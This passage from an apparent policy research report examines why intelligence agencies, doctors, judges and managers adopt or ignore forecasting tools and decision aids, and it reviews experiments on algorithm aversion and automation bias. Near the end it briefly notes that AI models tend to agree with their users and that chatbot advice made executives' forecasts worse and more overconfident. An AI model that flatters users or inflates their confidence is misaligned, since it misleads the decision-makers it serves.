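Stastny and Lehner (2018) ran the best test of the prediction market's accuracy in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*. They posted questions on the market that matched 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports. The reports mostly expressed likelihood in words, so experienced analysts who had not taken part in the market read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. The market was more accurate than these estimates, and reading the reports did not, on average,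 make the analysts' own forecasts more accurate.

Kent's story about Yugoslavia suggests why the comparison may have been unfair to the reports. If an author wrote "serious possibility" and meant 65%, but the reader took it to mean 30%, the report was scored on a forecast its author never made. A president could misread the report in the same way, though, so the test is still some evidence of how useful the reports were.

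Very few people used the market's results. One of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market over its lifetime. If so, it collected at least 9,500 forecasts (190,000 / 20) for every report that cited it. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the most senior estimates, took over the market for a time, then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was outside their research mission, and the funding ran out in 2020. The agencies circulated the tournament's training material, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to use its polling method in finished reports.

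Britain started its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. Within a year it had collected more than 10,000 forecasts from 1,300 people, The Economist reported. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes civil servants, intelligence professionals, diplomats and academics forecasting anonymously and debating their reasons. Anonymity should help junior staff disagree with their bosses. It is not publicly known whether a minister has ever changed a decision because of the platform, so its popularity is evidence that officials are interested in it, but only weak evidence that leaders rely on it.

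As late as the end of 2024, *Collaborative Intelligence* (Turan, Hickman and Barrett, 2024) urged the next US administration to use crowd forecasting for national security.

### What insiders blamed

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the market or the tournament, from regional analysts to a national security advisor. They sorted the answers into five explanations, and one person could give several:

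| Explanation | Interviewees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 | 60% |
| Leaders' lack of interest | 14 | 56% |
| Not knowing how well the tools worked | 12 | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 2 | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 2 | 8% |

The top three differ by only three people, so their order means little. The gap between them and the bottom two is much more reliable. Hardly anyone thought a better app or a clearer explanation of the algorithm would have saved the market.

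"Bureaucratic politics" also combines two different problems. Several interviewees described an organizational failure, in that no office was responsible for bringing new methods into reports. Others described a threat to people's standing, since the market gave a junior analyst's opinion as much weight as a senior one's. One interviewee thought that middle managers would fear a permanent record of their mistakes. The first group was not saying that analysts felt threatened, so the 60% figure overstates the evidence for fear.

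The complaints about leaders' interest were sharper. One interviewee said that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. This is sometimes true, but not always. Suppose an ambassador thinks that being caught in a coup would be ten times as bad as the figure 1, and that evacuating the embassy would cost 3 on the same scale. Evacuation is worthwhile if

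10p > 3, so p > 0.3.

The number matters whenever two estimates fall on opposite sides of a threshold for action, as when staff should stay at 20% but leave at 40%.

Another interviewee objected more convincingly that the tools' supporters had tried to make analysis more accurate when leaders wanted it to be more useful. A prediction market can put the chance of a coup at 35%, but that estimate comes without an explanation or advice on how to respond. *The Limits of Prediction* (Bobby W., 2019), an essay by a CIA analyst, describes a similar mismatch between what analysts can produce and what their readers expect.

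Many people seem to have been unaware of the evidence that the tools were accurate, rather than unconvinced by it. One interviewee said he had not used the platforms in his work as an analyst because he saw the forecasters as "people who were bored" and had no real job. Another suggested that the market had come too soon, before *Superforecasting* made the research well known.

These interviews have a serious weakness. The key question was how to get new forecasting initiatives past the research stage and make them permanent. People asked this will naturally talk about budgets, offices and powerful supporters, even if something else ended the old program. Samotin and colleagues also found most of their interviewees through forecasting projects or academic contacts, so they may have missed analysts who had looked at the market and thought it was bad.

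### Which obstacle mattered most?

If doubts about accuracy had been the main obstacle, the agencies should have used the tools more as the evidence improved. By 2018 they had the results of a four-year tournament and a published study in favor of their own market, yet the market closed two years later. Ignorance of the evidence certainly slowed adoption, but officials had to want better forecasts before they would look for tools that produce them.

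There was also fear for analysts' standing, but 4,300 people volunteered forecasts, so they can't all have been afraid of making them. Agencies have also adopted technology that frightened their staff. In 1960 the information scientist Joseph Becker wrote an article for the CIA's journal about what computers could do for intelligence work, such as sending each incoming cable to the analysts most likely to need it. Malphurs (2026) revisits the article in *We Have Been Here Before* and finds that Becker expected people to resist the machine "taking over". Becker thought the change would take five to seven years, require retraining and might cost tens of millions of dollars. Computers eventually became part of everyday intelligence work. They had the advantage of helping analysts with jobs they already had to do, whereas the prediction market added to their work.

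The main obstacle was probably a lack of demand from senior readers. A senior reader who regularly asked for the crowd's forecast would have given analysts a reason to consult it and a manager a reason to fund it. One interviewee proposed putting some of the forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, because offices would then compete to get their own work noticed in the same way. Kent's table began with a single question from a senior official, but Kent describes no leader who later insisted on odds in every estimate.

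An order to use the tools would probably not have been enough. Of the 25 interviewees, 60% wanted to require analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement, but others expected analysts to treat the requirement as a formality. Civilian agencies responded in roughly that way when President Johnson ordered them to adopt program budgeting.

Leaders were also indifferent partly because the tools gave probabilities without reasons, which are hard to act on. An AI advisor can give reasons and answer follow-up questions, so a leader who never cared about probabilities may like its explanation and never ask for one. Leaders can also consult an AI advisor without waiting for an agency to house and fund it. Malphurs notes that analysts can now try AI in ordinary language, whereas Becker's computer needed specialist operators, but warns that AI can spread quickly through a workforce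 while the institution absorbs it slowly.

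## When do doctors, judges and managers follow decision aids?

Doctors, judges and managers often overrule or ignore decision aids that would have helped them. They seem most likely to follow an aid that fits into their existing work, especially if somebody checks what happens when they ignore it. Their record is easier to study than that of leaders or intelligence agencies, because they make similar decisions thousands of times and researchers can often find out which ones turned out badly.

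### Simple formulas against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of about 20 studies that compared experts with simple formulas. Both used the same facts to predict the same outcome, such as whether a prisoner on parole would stay out of jail. The experts did not beat the formulas in any of the studies. Their weakness was in combining the facts into a prediction. They could still contribute a lot by providing impressions for a formula to use, such as a psychiatrist's rating of a patient.

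Most later studies also found formulas at least as accurate as experts. In his 1996 preface, quoted in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counted 136 studies, of which no more than 5% favored the experts. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas and other fixed procedures were about 10% more accurate than experts on average, and substantially more accurate in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Together, these figures imply that experts and formulas were similarly accurate in about half of the studies or more. Even then, the formula is the better choice if it costs less than an expert's time.

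A worked example shows why a formula is hard to beat. Suppose 100 prisoners look the same on paper, and 30 of them will commit another crime if released. A formula that predicts good behavior for all 100 is right 70 times. A parole officer who tries to pick out the 30 offenders, and gets k of them right, also wrongly picks 30 − k people who would have behaved. The officer's total of correct predictions is

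k + 70 − (30 − k) = 40 + 2k,

which is more than 70 only if k > 15. Picking 30 names at random would catch about nine offenders and give 58 correct predictions. The officer therefore needs a lot of real insight just to match a formula that has none.

A parole board could fairly object that this counts every mistake equally, even though a violent crime is much worse than a needless year in prison. A formula can give some mistakes more weight than others, but somebody has to choose the weights. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that Meehl's result applies to problems with few possible outcomes and machine-readable data, where people judge the predictions only on average. Parole fits this description quite well, but a decision to go to war doesn't.

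Professional practice changed very little at first. Researchers were already studying parole prediction in the 1920s, according to Recht. Kentucky began using some sort of algorithm for pretrial custody decisions in the 1970s but made it mandatory only in 2011, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. Many companies still let managers choose whom to hire based on interviews and resumes decades after Meehl's book.

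### MYCIN never reached the wards

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics to doctors. It had about 450 rules and a list of 120 organisms. To test whether a particular organism was causing an infection, MYCIN found the rules for identifying it and prompted the doctor for the facts those rules required. It then weighed the evidence and chose drugs to cover the most likely and most dangerous causes.

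Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the computer program MYCIN on ten difficult meningitis cases. The program, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended a treatment from the same written summaries. Eight outside specialists then rated these recommendations, along with the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing that one set came from a computer.

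| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% |
| Best Stanford specialist | 50 | 62.5% |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 57.5% |
| Average of five Stanford specialists | 44.4 | 55.5% |
| Medical student | 24 | 30% |

MYCIN led the best specialist by only two ratings, a margin too small to conclude that the program was better. But its performance was clearly comparable to the specialists', and it never failed to cover a treatable infection. The raters also disagreed with each other. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted to add a second drug and rated MYCIN's answer unacceptable.

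By the time the evaluation appeared, the team had retired MYCIN's knowledge of infectious diseases. *Major Lessons from This Work*, a retrospective by the program's builders, says they had planned to test it on hospital wards but never did. MYCIN ran on expensive research computers that hospitals didn't have, and it covered only a few kinds of infection. Consultations were slow, and the program controlled the conversation, so doctors couldn't start with the facts they thought mattered. Funding for the medical side of the project also ran out after three years.

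MYCIN is therefore poor evidence that doctors distrust machines. It was too expensive and inconvenient to reach most doctors, so they never had the chance to reject it, though some might have. Its builders suspected that doctors at a teaching hospital didn't want help with antibiotics, and their survey supported their impression that doctors won't accept a program unless it explains its reasoning.

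The builders admitted they had been naive to expect good performance and a real medical need to be enough. Their next program, ONCOCIN, advised on cancer treatment, a field they chose where doctors already filled in a standard sheet for each patient. They let doctors enter the data on a special keypad. ONCOCIN went better, and they reported that doctors would use a decision aid in a carefully chosen setting.

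### Kentucky's judges drift back to old habits

A 2011 Kentucky law required a risk assessment before judges decided whether to grant a defendant pretrial release. The state hoped this would reduce its jail population. *Roadblock to Reform* summarizes research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac on Kentucky and Virginia, which they chose partly because statewide reforms gave them many cases to analyze. They found that many judges ignored the recommendations that came with the risk scores.

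The effect also faded in Kentucky. The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the initial benefit had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, less than five years after the law passed. Nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them. This lack of oversight is a plausible cause of the decline, though a trend in one state isn't enough to prove it. In McNamara's Pentagon, by contrast, a military service that ignored his analysts had to face them again at the next budget.

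The judges may have had good reasons for some of their decisions, since they could see things that the score left out and critics questioned the data behind the scores. But The Intercept cites a 2019 study in which Kentucky judges were more likely to override a "moderate" score and demand cash bail when the defendant was Black. Stevenson said that judges read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as higher risk for Black defendants. The label was vague enough for judges to interpret it according to their expectations, as Sherman Kent's colleagues did with "serious possibility".

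Judges also get lopsided feedback. A judge may well hear about it when someone they released commits a crime, but nobody finds out when someone they jailed would have behaved well. A judge who learns from experience could therefore become steadily more cautious than the evidence warrants, regardless of the scores.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

The best measurement of how much overruling an aid worsens decisions comes from a hiring test. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms hiring for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call center work. Their data covered nearly 266,000 hires, about a third of them made after the firms had introduced an online test. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they liked.

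The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer. This matters because half of all workers leave within 99 days, and new workers spend their first weeks in paid training. The benefit seemed to grow over time, perhaps because managers were learning how to use the test.

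To measure how often managers overruled the test, the researchers counted every pairing in which a manager hired a lower-rated applicant and left a higher-rated one without a job. They divided this by the largest number of such pairings possible. Suppose a manager has two jobs to fill, three green applicants and two yellow ones. If the manager hires one of each color, the yellow worker has been chosen over two greens, which makes two pairings. Hiring both yellows over all three greens would have made six, so the manager's exception rate is

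2 / 6 ≈ 33%.

The average exception rate was 22% across 445 managers. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation above the average hired people who stayed 6 to 7% less time. If managers had been using good private information, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. The test also did much less good where managers often overruled it. It lengthened job tenure by about 26% (0.23 on a logarithmic scale) at locations with an average exception rate, but by about 9% (0.09) at locations one standard deviation above that rate.

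The study was observational, and its main weakness is that the researchers couldn't see job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned the job down would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. But the result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs. They also compared workers from the same group of applicants who started at different times. Greens who were passed over for a red applicant and hired later stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellows stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only 4% longer than the yellow, a difference too uncertain to mean much.

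Data on output per hour, available for about a quarter of the workers, showed no sign that managers were overruling the test to hire people who would be more productive but leave sooner. So at least some of the overruling was probably algorithm aversion, whether the managers distrusted the test or just liked a candidate.

Hoffman and colleagues warn against applying the result to more complex work, and cite evidence that human reviewers of scientific proposals add information that a CV doesn't contain. A prime minister's choice of negotiator is more like reviewing those proposals than hiring call center staff.

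### A trial of AI in breast cancer screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a trial there randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard procedure or screening with AI. The AI system's output determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan and helped them spot possible cancers.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the full results in January 2026:

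| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The cancers that appear between screenings matter most, because some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm. Given the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the rates come to about 82 such cancers with AI and 93 without. This difference, which the news site ecancer reported as a 12% reduction, could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show only that the rate with AI was not more than 20% higher. It narrowly met that goal, as the data ruled out an increase of more than 18%.

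AI also cut the amount of reading radiologists had to do by 44%, according to earlier results from the trial summarized in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). This gives hospitals a reason to want the system even if it is only as accurate as two people, particularly where radiologists are scarce. MYCIN, by contrast, gave good advice but added to busy doctors' work.

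The trial measured accuracy, not how often radiologists followed the AI's suggestions. The AI also chose whether each scan got one reader or two. The screening program had given it that choice in advance, so radiologists didn't have to decide scan by scan whether to trust it. When an organization adopts an aid by rule, its staff avoid the daily temptation to overrule it, and a randomized trial gives the organization good grounds for adopting the rule.

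### Reasons that recur across professions

Yu, Chen and colleagues interviewed people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, who gave reasons for using or avoiding AI. These fell into four groups: their professional background, their view of the model, the consequences for themselves, and the effects on others such as patients and employers.

The same kind of tool could be common in one field and rare in another. Journalists, lawyers and public officials used AI to search large collections of documents, but the doctors said that their colleagues seldom did the same with patient records. Doctors already had established ways of assessing risk, and they worried about malpractice. One interviewee did not want to follow an algorithm's instructions unless its makers also took over the liability. A lawyer objected to risk scores because a defense attorney can cross-examine a probation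 officer but not a score.

Several interviewees also said that AI fitted poorly into their existing work. They were more comfortable using it for low-stakes administrative tasks. The researchers recruited partly from people who had published on AI in their field, so the interviewees probably know and think more about AI than most professionals do. Even so, people in very different jobs mentioned workflow problems and fear of blame, and MYCIN's builders had also struggled with workflow decades earlier.

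### Do strategic decisions meet the same conditions?

The field cases and interviews suggest four conditions that help an aid to spread:

| Decision | Fast feedback | Many similar cases | Clear owner of errors | Fit with existing work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics (MYCIN) | Yes | Yes | The doctor | Poor |
| Bail in Kentucky | Only on people released | Yes | Nobody checked use of the scores | Good |
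| Hiring | For the firm, less for the manager | Yes | Weak | Good |
| Mammography | About two years | Yes | The radiologist | Good |
| Strategic decisions | Rare | No | The leader | Often good |

Four aids are too few to show which condition matters most. But all four had plenty of similar cases to work on, and two still ran into trouble with their intended users, so having many similar cases is not enough by itself.

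Strategic decisions seldom bring fast feedback. A minister may learn within sixty days whether a rival has retaliated against a sanction, but it can take a decade to see whether an alliance was a mistake. The Swedish screening trial had a fairly clear outcome to measure, yet it took almost five years from the first patient to the full results. A general-purpose AI model would be long out of date by then. Advice that changes a decision can also hide what would have happened otherwise, just as jailing a defendant hides what they would have done if released.

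Leaders also face too few similar cases. Suppose a minister makes the right choice 70% of the time alone and would do so 80% of the time with an AI advisor. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 290

decisions with the advisor and another 290 without it. At one decision a month, the trial would last 48 years. Several ministers could pool their decisions and finish sooner, but they would then have to treat a bank sanction and a troop withdrawal as the same kind of case.

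Leaders usually get the blame for errors in strategy, because voters and journalists know who is responsible for a failed war. This may not favor AI advice, since fear of blame can push a leader towards an aid or away from it. Responsibility is less clear at lower levels, where an analyst whose AI-assisted paragraph misleads a president may never hear what happened.

The main advantage of AI advisors is that they fit the way leaders already work. Leaders ask people for advice and read short written briefs, and a chatbot can provide either. It needs no special computer, covers almost any subject and lets the user begin wherever they like, which removes most of the obstacles that kept doctors from using MYCIN. One of Recht's limits on formulas, that they need numerical inputs, also applies less to language models, which can read a diplomatic cable as written. His other limits remain, because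 a crisis can end in many ways and a leader cares about the outcome of one particular war rather than the average across many.

Convenience could therefore lead leaders to rely on AI advisors quickly, long before anyone has good evidence that the advice is better than what they used before. In the hiring study, by contrast, managers overruled the test even though the evidence favored it.

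## Do experts distrust machine advice or follow it too readily?

In experiments, experts tend to give machine advice too little weight, largely because they give all advice too little weight. They also sometimes follow bad machine advice. Senior decision-makers are hard to recruit for studies, so most of the evidence comes from students, online workers, cadets and soldiers.

### Measuring how far advice moves someone

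Psychologists often measure reliance by the weight of advice. A person makes an estimate, sees some advice and then estimates again:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a minister puts the chance of retaliation at 40%, an AI advisor puts it at 60%, and the minister settles on 45%. The weight is

(45 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.25,

so the minister has moved a quarter of the way. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it outright. If the minister's first estimate is already 60%, the formula divides by zero, so it can't show whether agreement with the AI made the minister surer.

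The best weight depends on whose errors are smaller. Let m be the minister's average squared error and a the advisor's. If neither consistently guesses too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate weight is

m / (m + a).

If the two judges are equally good, the best weight is therefore 0.5. If the advisor's typical error is half the minister's, then a is a quarter of m and the best weight is 0.8. Earlier research cited in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people usually move only 30 to 35% of the way toward another person's estimate. The minister in the example moves slightly less than that.

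### People give up on a model after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people distrust machines. In its first study, 361 people acted as a business school admissions officer and used details such as test scores and interview quality to predict how well real students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Some participants first got feedback on 15 students, showing the model's errors, their own, or both, while a control group got no feedback. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus on ten more students.

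People's errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's on this task, and 90 to 97% larger on another, ranking US states by their number of air passengers. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. In most of the studies, this was true even of people who had watched it beat the human. Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it every time, while seeing a person's larger errors usually did not have that effect on their confidence in the person.

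People may be harsher on the model because they expect a person to learn from a mistake and a machine to repeat it. Another reason, according to a public-sector interviewee in the study by Yu and colleagues, is that an algorithm's mistake is harder to explain than a person's, which colleagues can blame on a lack of due diligence.

People are much more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its answers. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, told participants that a model's predictions of students' maths results were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use all its predictions unchanged or not use it at all, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it.

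People were more likely to choose the model when they could adjust its predictions, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. In a later study, 71% chose the model when they could adjust its predictions by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5 and 68% when it was 2, compared with 47% when they could change nothing. People also adjusted the predictions by less than they were allowed to, with those who had a limit of 10 moving them by 5 on average.

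Leaders should therefore have less reason to resist an AI advisor than these participants had to resist a fixed model, because a leader makes the final decision and can change the advice at will. But people with too much freedom to change good advice can waste it. In one study, people who could overrule half of the model's predictions by any amount chose to use the model far more often than people who couldn't change its predictions, yet the two groups' final forecasts were about equally accurate. The managers who overruled a hiring test also wasted good advice.

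### Security professionals discount advice from anyone

Logg and colleagues got what looks like the opposite result. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them an estimate of about 163 pounds, which was almost exactly right. Half read that the figure was other people's average estimate, and half that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. The weight of advice was 0.30 when the figure was attributed to people and 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm. People also preferred the algorithm's advice when predicting the rank of pop songs, and even when predicting how attractive and funny someone would find a potential date. The researchers described the attraction study to 119 academics, mostly specialists in judgment, who on average predicted that people would prefer human advice.

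The last experiment compared 301 online workers with 70 US national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors. Everyone guessed the weight in the photograph and made three forecasts, with advice from a public forecasting tournament. The online workers again gave more weight to advice from an "algorithm" than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, less than the 30% typical for human advice.

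Logg and colleagues conclude that this stubbornness made the professionals less accurate. The online workers did beat them when the advice carried the "algorithm" label, which is embarrassing for people who forecast as part of their job. But the forecasts themselves are weak support for this conclusion:

| Event | Advice | Did it happen? | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | No, it delivered 76,230 | 0.04 |
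| A North American or EU government, or the EU, imposes sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes, on 29 December | 0.77 |
| Britain formally starts to leave the EU before July 2017 | 54% | Yes | 0.21 |

The advice had an average Brier score of 0.34, worse than the 0.25 that anyone could get by answering 50% every time. Ignoring it would still have hurt professionals whose own guesses were even worse, but three questions are far too few to show that professionals should generally have given advice more weight. The evidence that they gave it little weight is much stronger, and it fits an earlier study in which practicing attorneys were less likely than law students to use advice about a verdict.

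### How can both results be true?

The two teams mostly measured different things. Logg and colleagues tested people who had not yet seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had not seen the model make mistakes also tended to choose it, or at least didn't avoid it. The aversion appeared among people who had received feedback showing the model's mistakes.

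People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. When Logg and colleagues let people choose whose estimate would decide their bonus, 88% preferred an algorithm to another participant, but only 66% preferred it to themselves. Some of what looks like distrust of machines is therefore overconfidence, and a minister who ignores an AI advisor may ignore an ambassador's advice just as readily.

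An all-or-nothing choice can also make a moderate view look extreme. Suppose someone estimates 40 and would move to 48 after an algorithm advises 60. That gives the advice a weight of 0.4, more than people usually give to human advice. But if the same person has to choose between 40 and 60, they may well keep 40 and seem to have rejected the algorithm completely.

People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still rely on it too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from an algorithm that drew on 314 people, and others that it came from one person. If everyone's errors were equally large and unrelated, the best weights would be 314/315, or almost 1, for the algorithm and 0.5 for the person. The actual weights were 0.34 and 0.24, so the shortfall was larger for the algorithm.

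### What the West Point study found

Military experiments come closer to the decisions this report covers. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice said to come from either an AI or a human analyst. This adviser was described as either having undergone "extensive testing and training" or still being tested and trained. Participants could keep their first answer or switch.

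People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most willing to switch after AI advice. The estimated rate of switching was 20% for people with the least background, 25% near the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. If so, a prime minister who started using a chatbot a few months ago may be at a particularly risky stage. But the differences are modest, and switching isn't always a mistake, since some of the advice was right.

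Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Answers changed after advice, over all rounds with advice | 14% | 23% |
| "Baseline" switching rate, from the comparison of advisors | 6.5% | 11.6% |
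| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong, in easier rounds | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Kahn and colleagues report two pairs of switching rates. In the summary statistics, which cover both human and AI advice, right and wrong, cadets switched 14% of the time and civilians 23%. In the section comparing types of advisor, the rates are 6.5% and 11.6%, and Kahn and colleagues don't explain why they are about half as large. In both pairs, cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as civilians, so the main comparison doesn't depend on which pair is right, though the actual rates are less certain.

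Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the advisor was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, but they switched about as often for AI advice (6.5%) as for human advice (6.1%). For the civilians, neither the testing nor the type of advisor made a significant difference. The cadets' attitude seems sensible, because a test record is a better reason to trust an advisor than whether it is a machine. However, the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random, so the "well-tested" advisor wasn't more accurate, and the cadets would have responded the same way to a false label.

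The result on automation bias looks fairly solid. The cadets were better at identifying aircraft and so needed advice less, but the gap between them and the civilians remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. The gap may even be larger than the headline figures show. Each round had only two possible answers, so wrong advice could mislead only someone who started out right. If half of the AI advice was wrong, and first answers were as accurate as during practice, cadets started out right in about 199 of the easier rounds with wrong AI advice and switched in 20 of them (10%). Civilians started out right in about 414 and switched in 143 (35%).

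The figures on algorithm aversion are much less useful. Kahn and colleagues report almost equal rates, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians, and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. But they count as aversion any round in which the AI was right and the person didn't switch. This appears to include people who had the right answer already and sensibly kept it when the AI agreed. The totals fit this reading. If 702 civilians each did five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions gave AI advice, there should be about

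702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560

such rounds, and the paper counts 1,592. If it had counted only disagreements, the total should have been much smaller.

Training may explain the cadets' advantage, since West Point teaches all of them about AI, but the study can't prove it. Cadets differ from civilians in many other ways, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The civilians answered in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot, and the cadets answered three years later. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets are also about 22 years old, younger than most of the people who will decide whether to start a war in the next decade.

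### Approving strikes that could kill civilians

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested people closer to real military decisions, in two experiments that used a replica of an AI targeting system with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), by one of the same researchers, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants got more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

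The West Point cadets made almost no distinction between humans and machines, while the Israeli personnel did. This may be because the cadets had little to lose if they misidentified a drawing of an aircraft, whereas the Israeli scenarios asked people to imagine killing bystanders. But the two groups also differ in age, experience and country, so this explanation is only a guess.

The Israeli result leaves open whether the participants were wrong to prefer the human officers, because a lower approval rate doesn't mean a source was worse. Extra detail could also make people approve more strikes without making the recommendations more accurate.

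A reader commenting on Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, also cautions that people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. An officer who has already approved forty targets that day might examine the next one less carefully than a volunteer examines a scenario. The Australian Army Research Centre tried to get closer to real behavior by putting people through realistic simulations instead of only asking them questions. It found that people who work with an AI system may not always consider its data, so some apparent distrust may be inattention.

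### Advice that people already agree with

People may also accept advice because it supports what they already believed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports an experiment in the Netherlands in which 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference.

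The researchers then repeated the test with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and did not find the pattern. They suspect this was because a scandal had just broken over the Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, which probably made the officials alert to this kind of mistake. The study is therefore decent evidence that people use advice selectively, but not that officials always do. None of its three experiments found that people trusted an algorithm more than an equivalent human expert.

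Disagreement doesn't always make people dismiss advice. In the experiment by Logg and colleagues, where people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, their first guesses didn't predict how much they relied on the advice. But few people have strong feelings about a stranger's weight. President Lee's and Na Kyung-won's rival Gemini answers are closer to what happens in politics, where each side can keep asking until it gets an answer it likes, and AI models' tendency to agree with their users makes this even easier.

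Selective use of AI advice is easy to miss in the data. Suppose an AI advisor agrees with a minister on 15 of 20 questions, and the minister follows its advice only on those 15. A survey would show that the minister follows the AI 75% of the time, even though the AI hasn't changed any decisions. The AI may still have done harm if it made the minister more confident in a bad plan.

### Experiments with language models

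Most of these experiments used a simple statistical model or a written statement that an algorithm had produced a number. A chatbot can argue, sound certain and answer objections, which could make people follow it more readily.

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chip company Nvidia a month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with ChatGPT, and the others with each other. The ChatGPT group became more optimistic and more confident, and its forecasts were worse. This is the opposite of what the security professionals did, and it suggests that business experience doesn't protect people from being swayed by a fluent answer. The study's weakness is that everyone forecast the same price, so the optimists could have been more accurate if Nvidia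 had had a better month.

The effect on confidence also appears in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), which found that help from a language model made people's answers more accurate but more than doubled their overconfidence. For example, someone who gets 60% of questions right but feels 65% sure is overconfident by 5 points. With the model's help, the same person might get 70% right and feel 81% sure, an 11-point gap. A leader in that position would make better forecasts but still take too many risks based on them.

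Users' trust can also be a poor match for the quality of the answers. In a small experiment, *Adjust for Trust* paired two groups of 30 people with a language model. Among people who reported low trust, the under-reliance rate was 65.1%. Those with high trust over-relied on the assistant, accepting 56.4% of the wrong answers that contradicted their own. When the assistant adapted to the user's trust, for example by explaining its answer when trust was low, the two rates fell to 44.4% and 42.4%, a useful improvement that still left both high.

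Explanations do not reliably fix the problem. They closed the gap between human and AI advice in the Israeli experiment, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that studies of their effect on reliance conflict. It cites more encouraging findings about systems that state their uncertainty, which can help people spot unreliable advice. A minister might benefit more from reading "I have little evidence about this general's intentions" than from reading more reasons why the general will back down.

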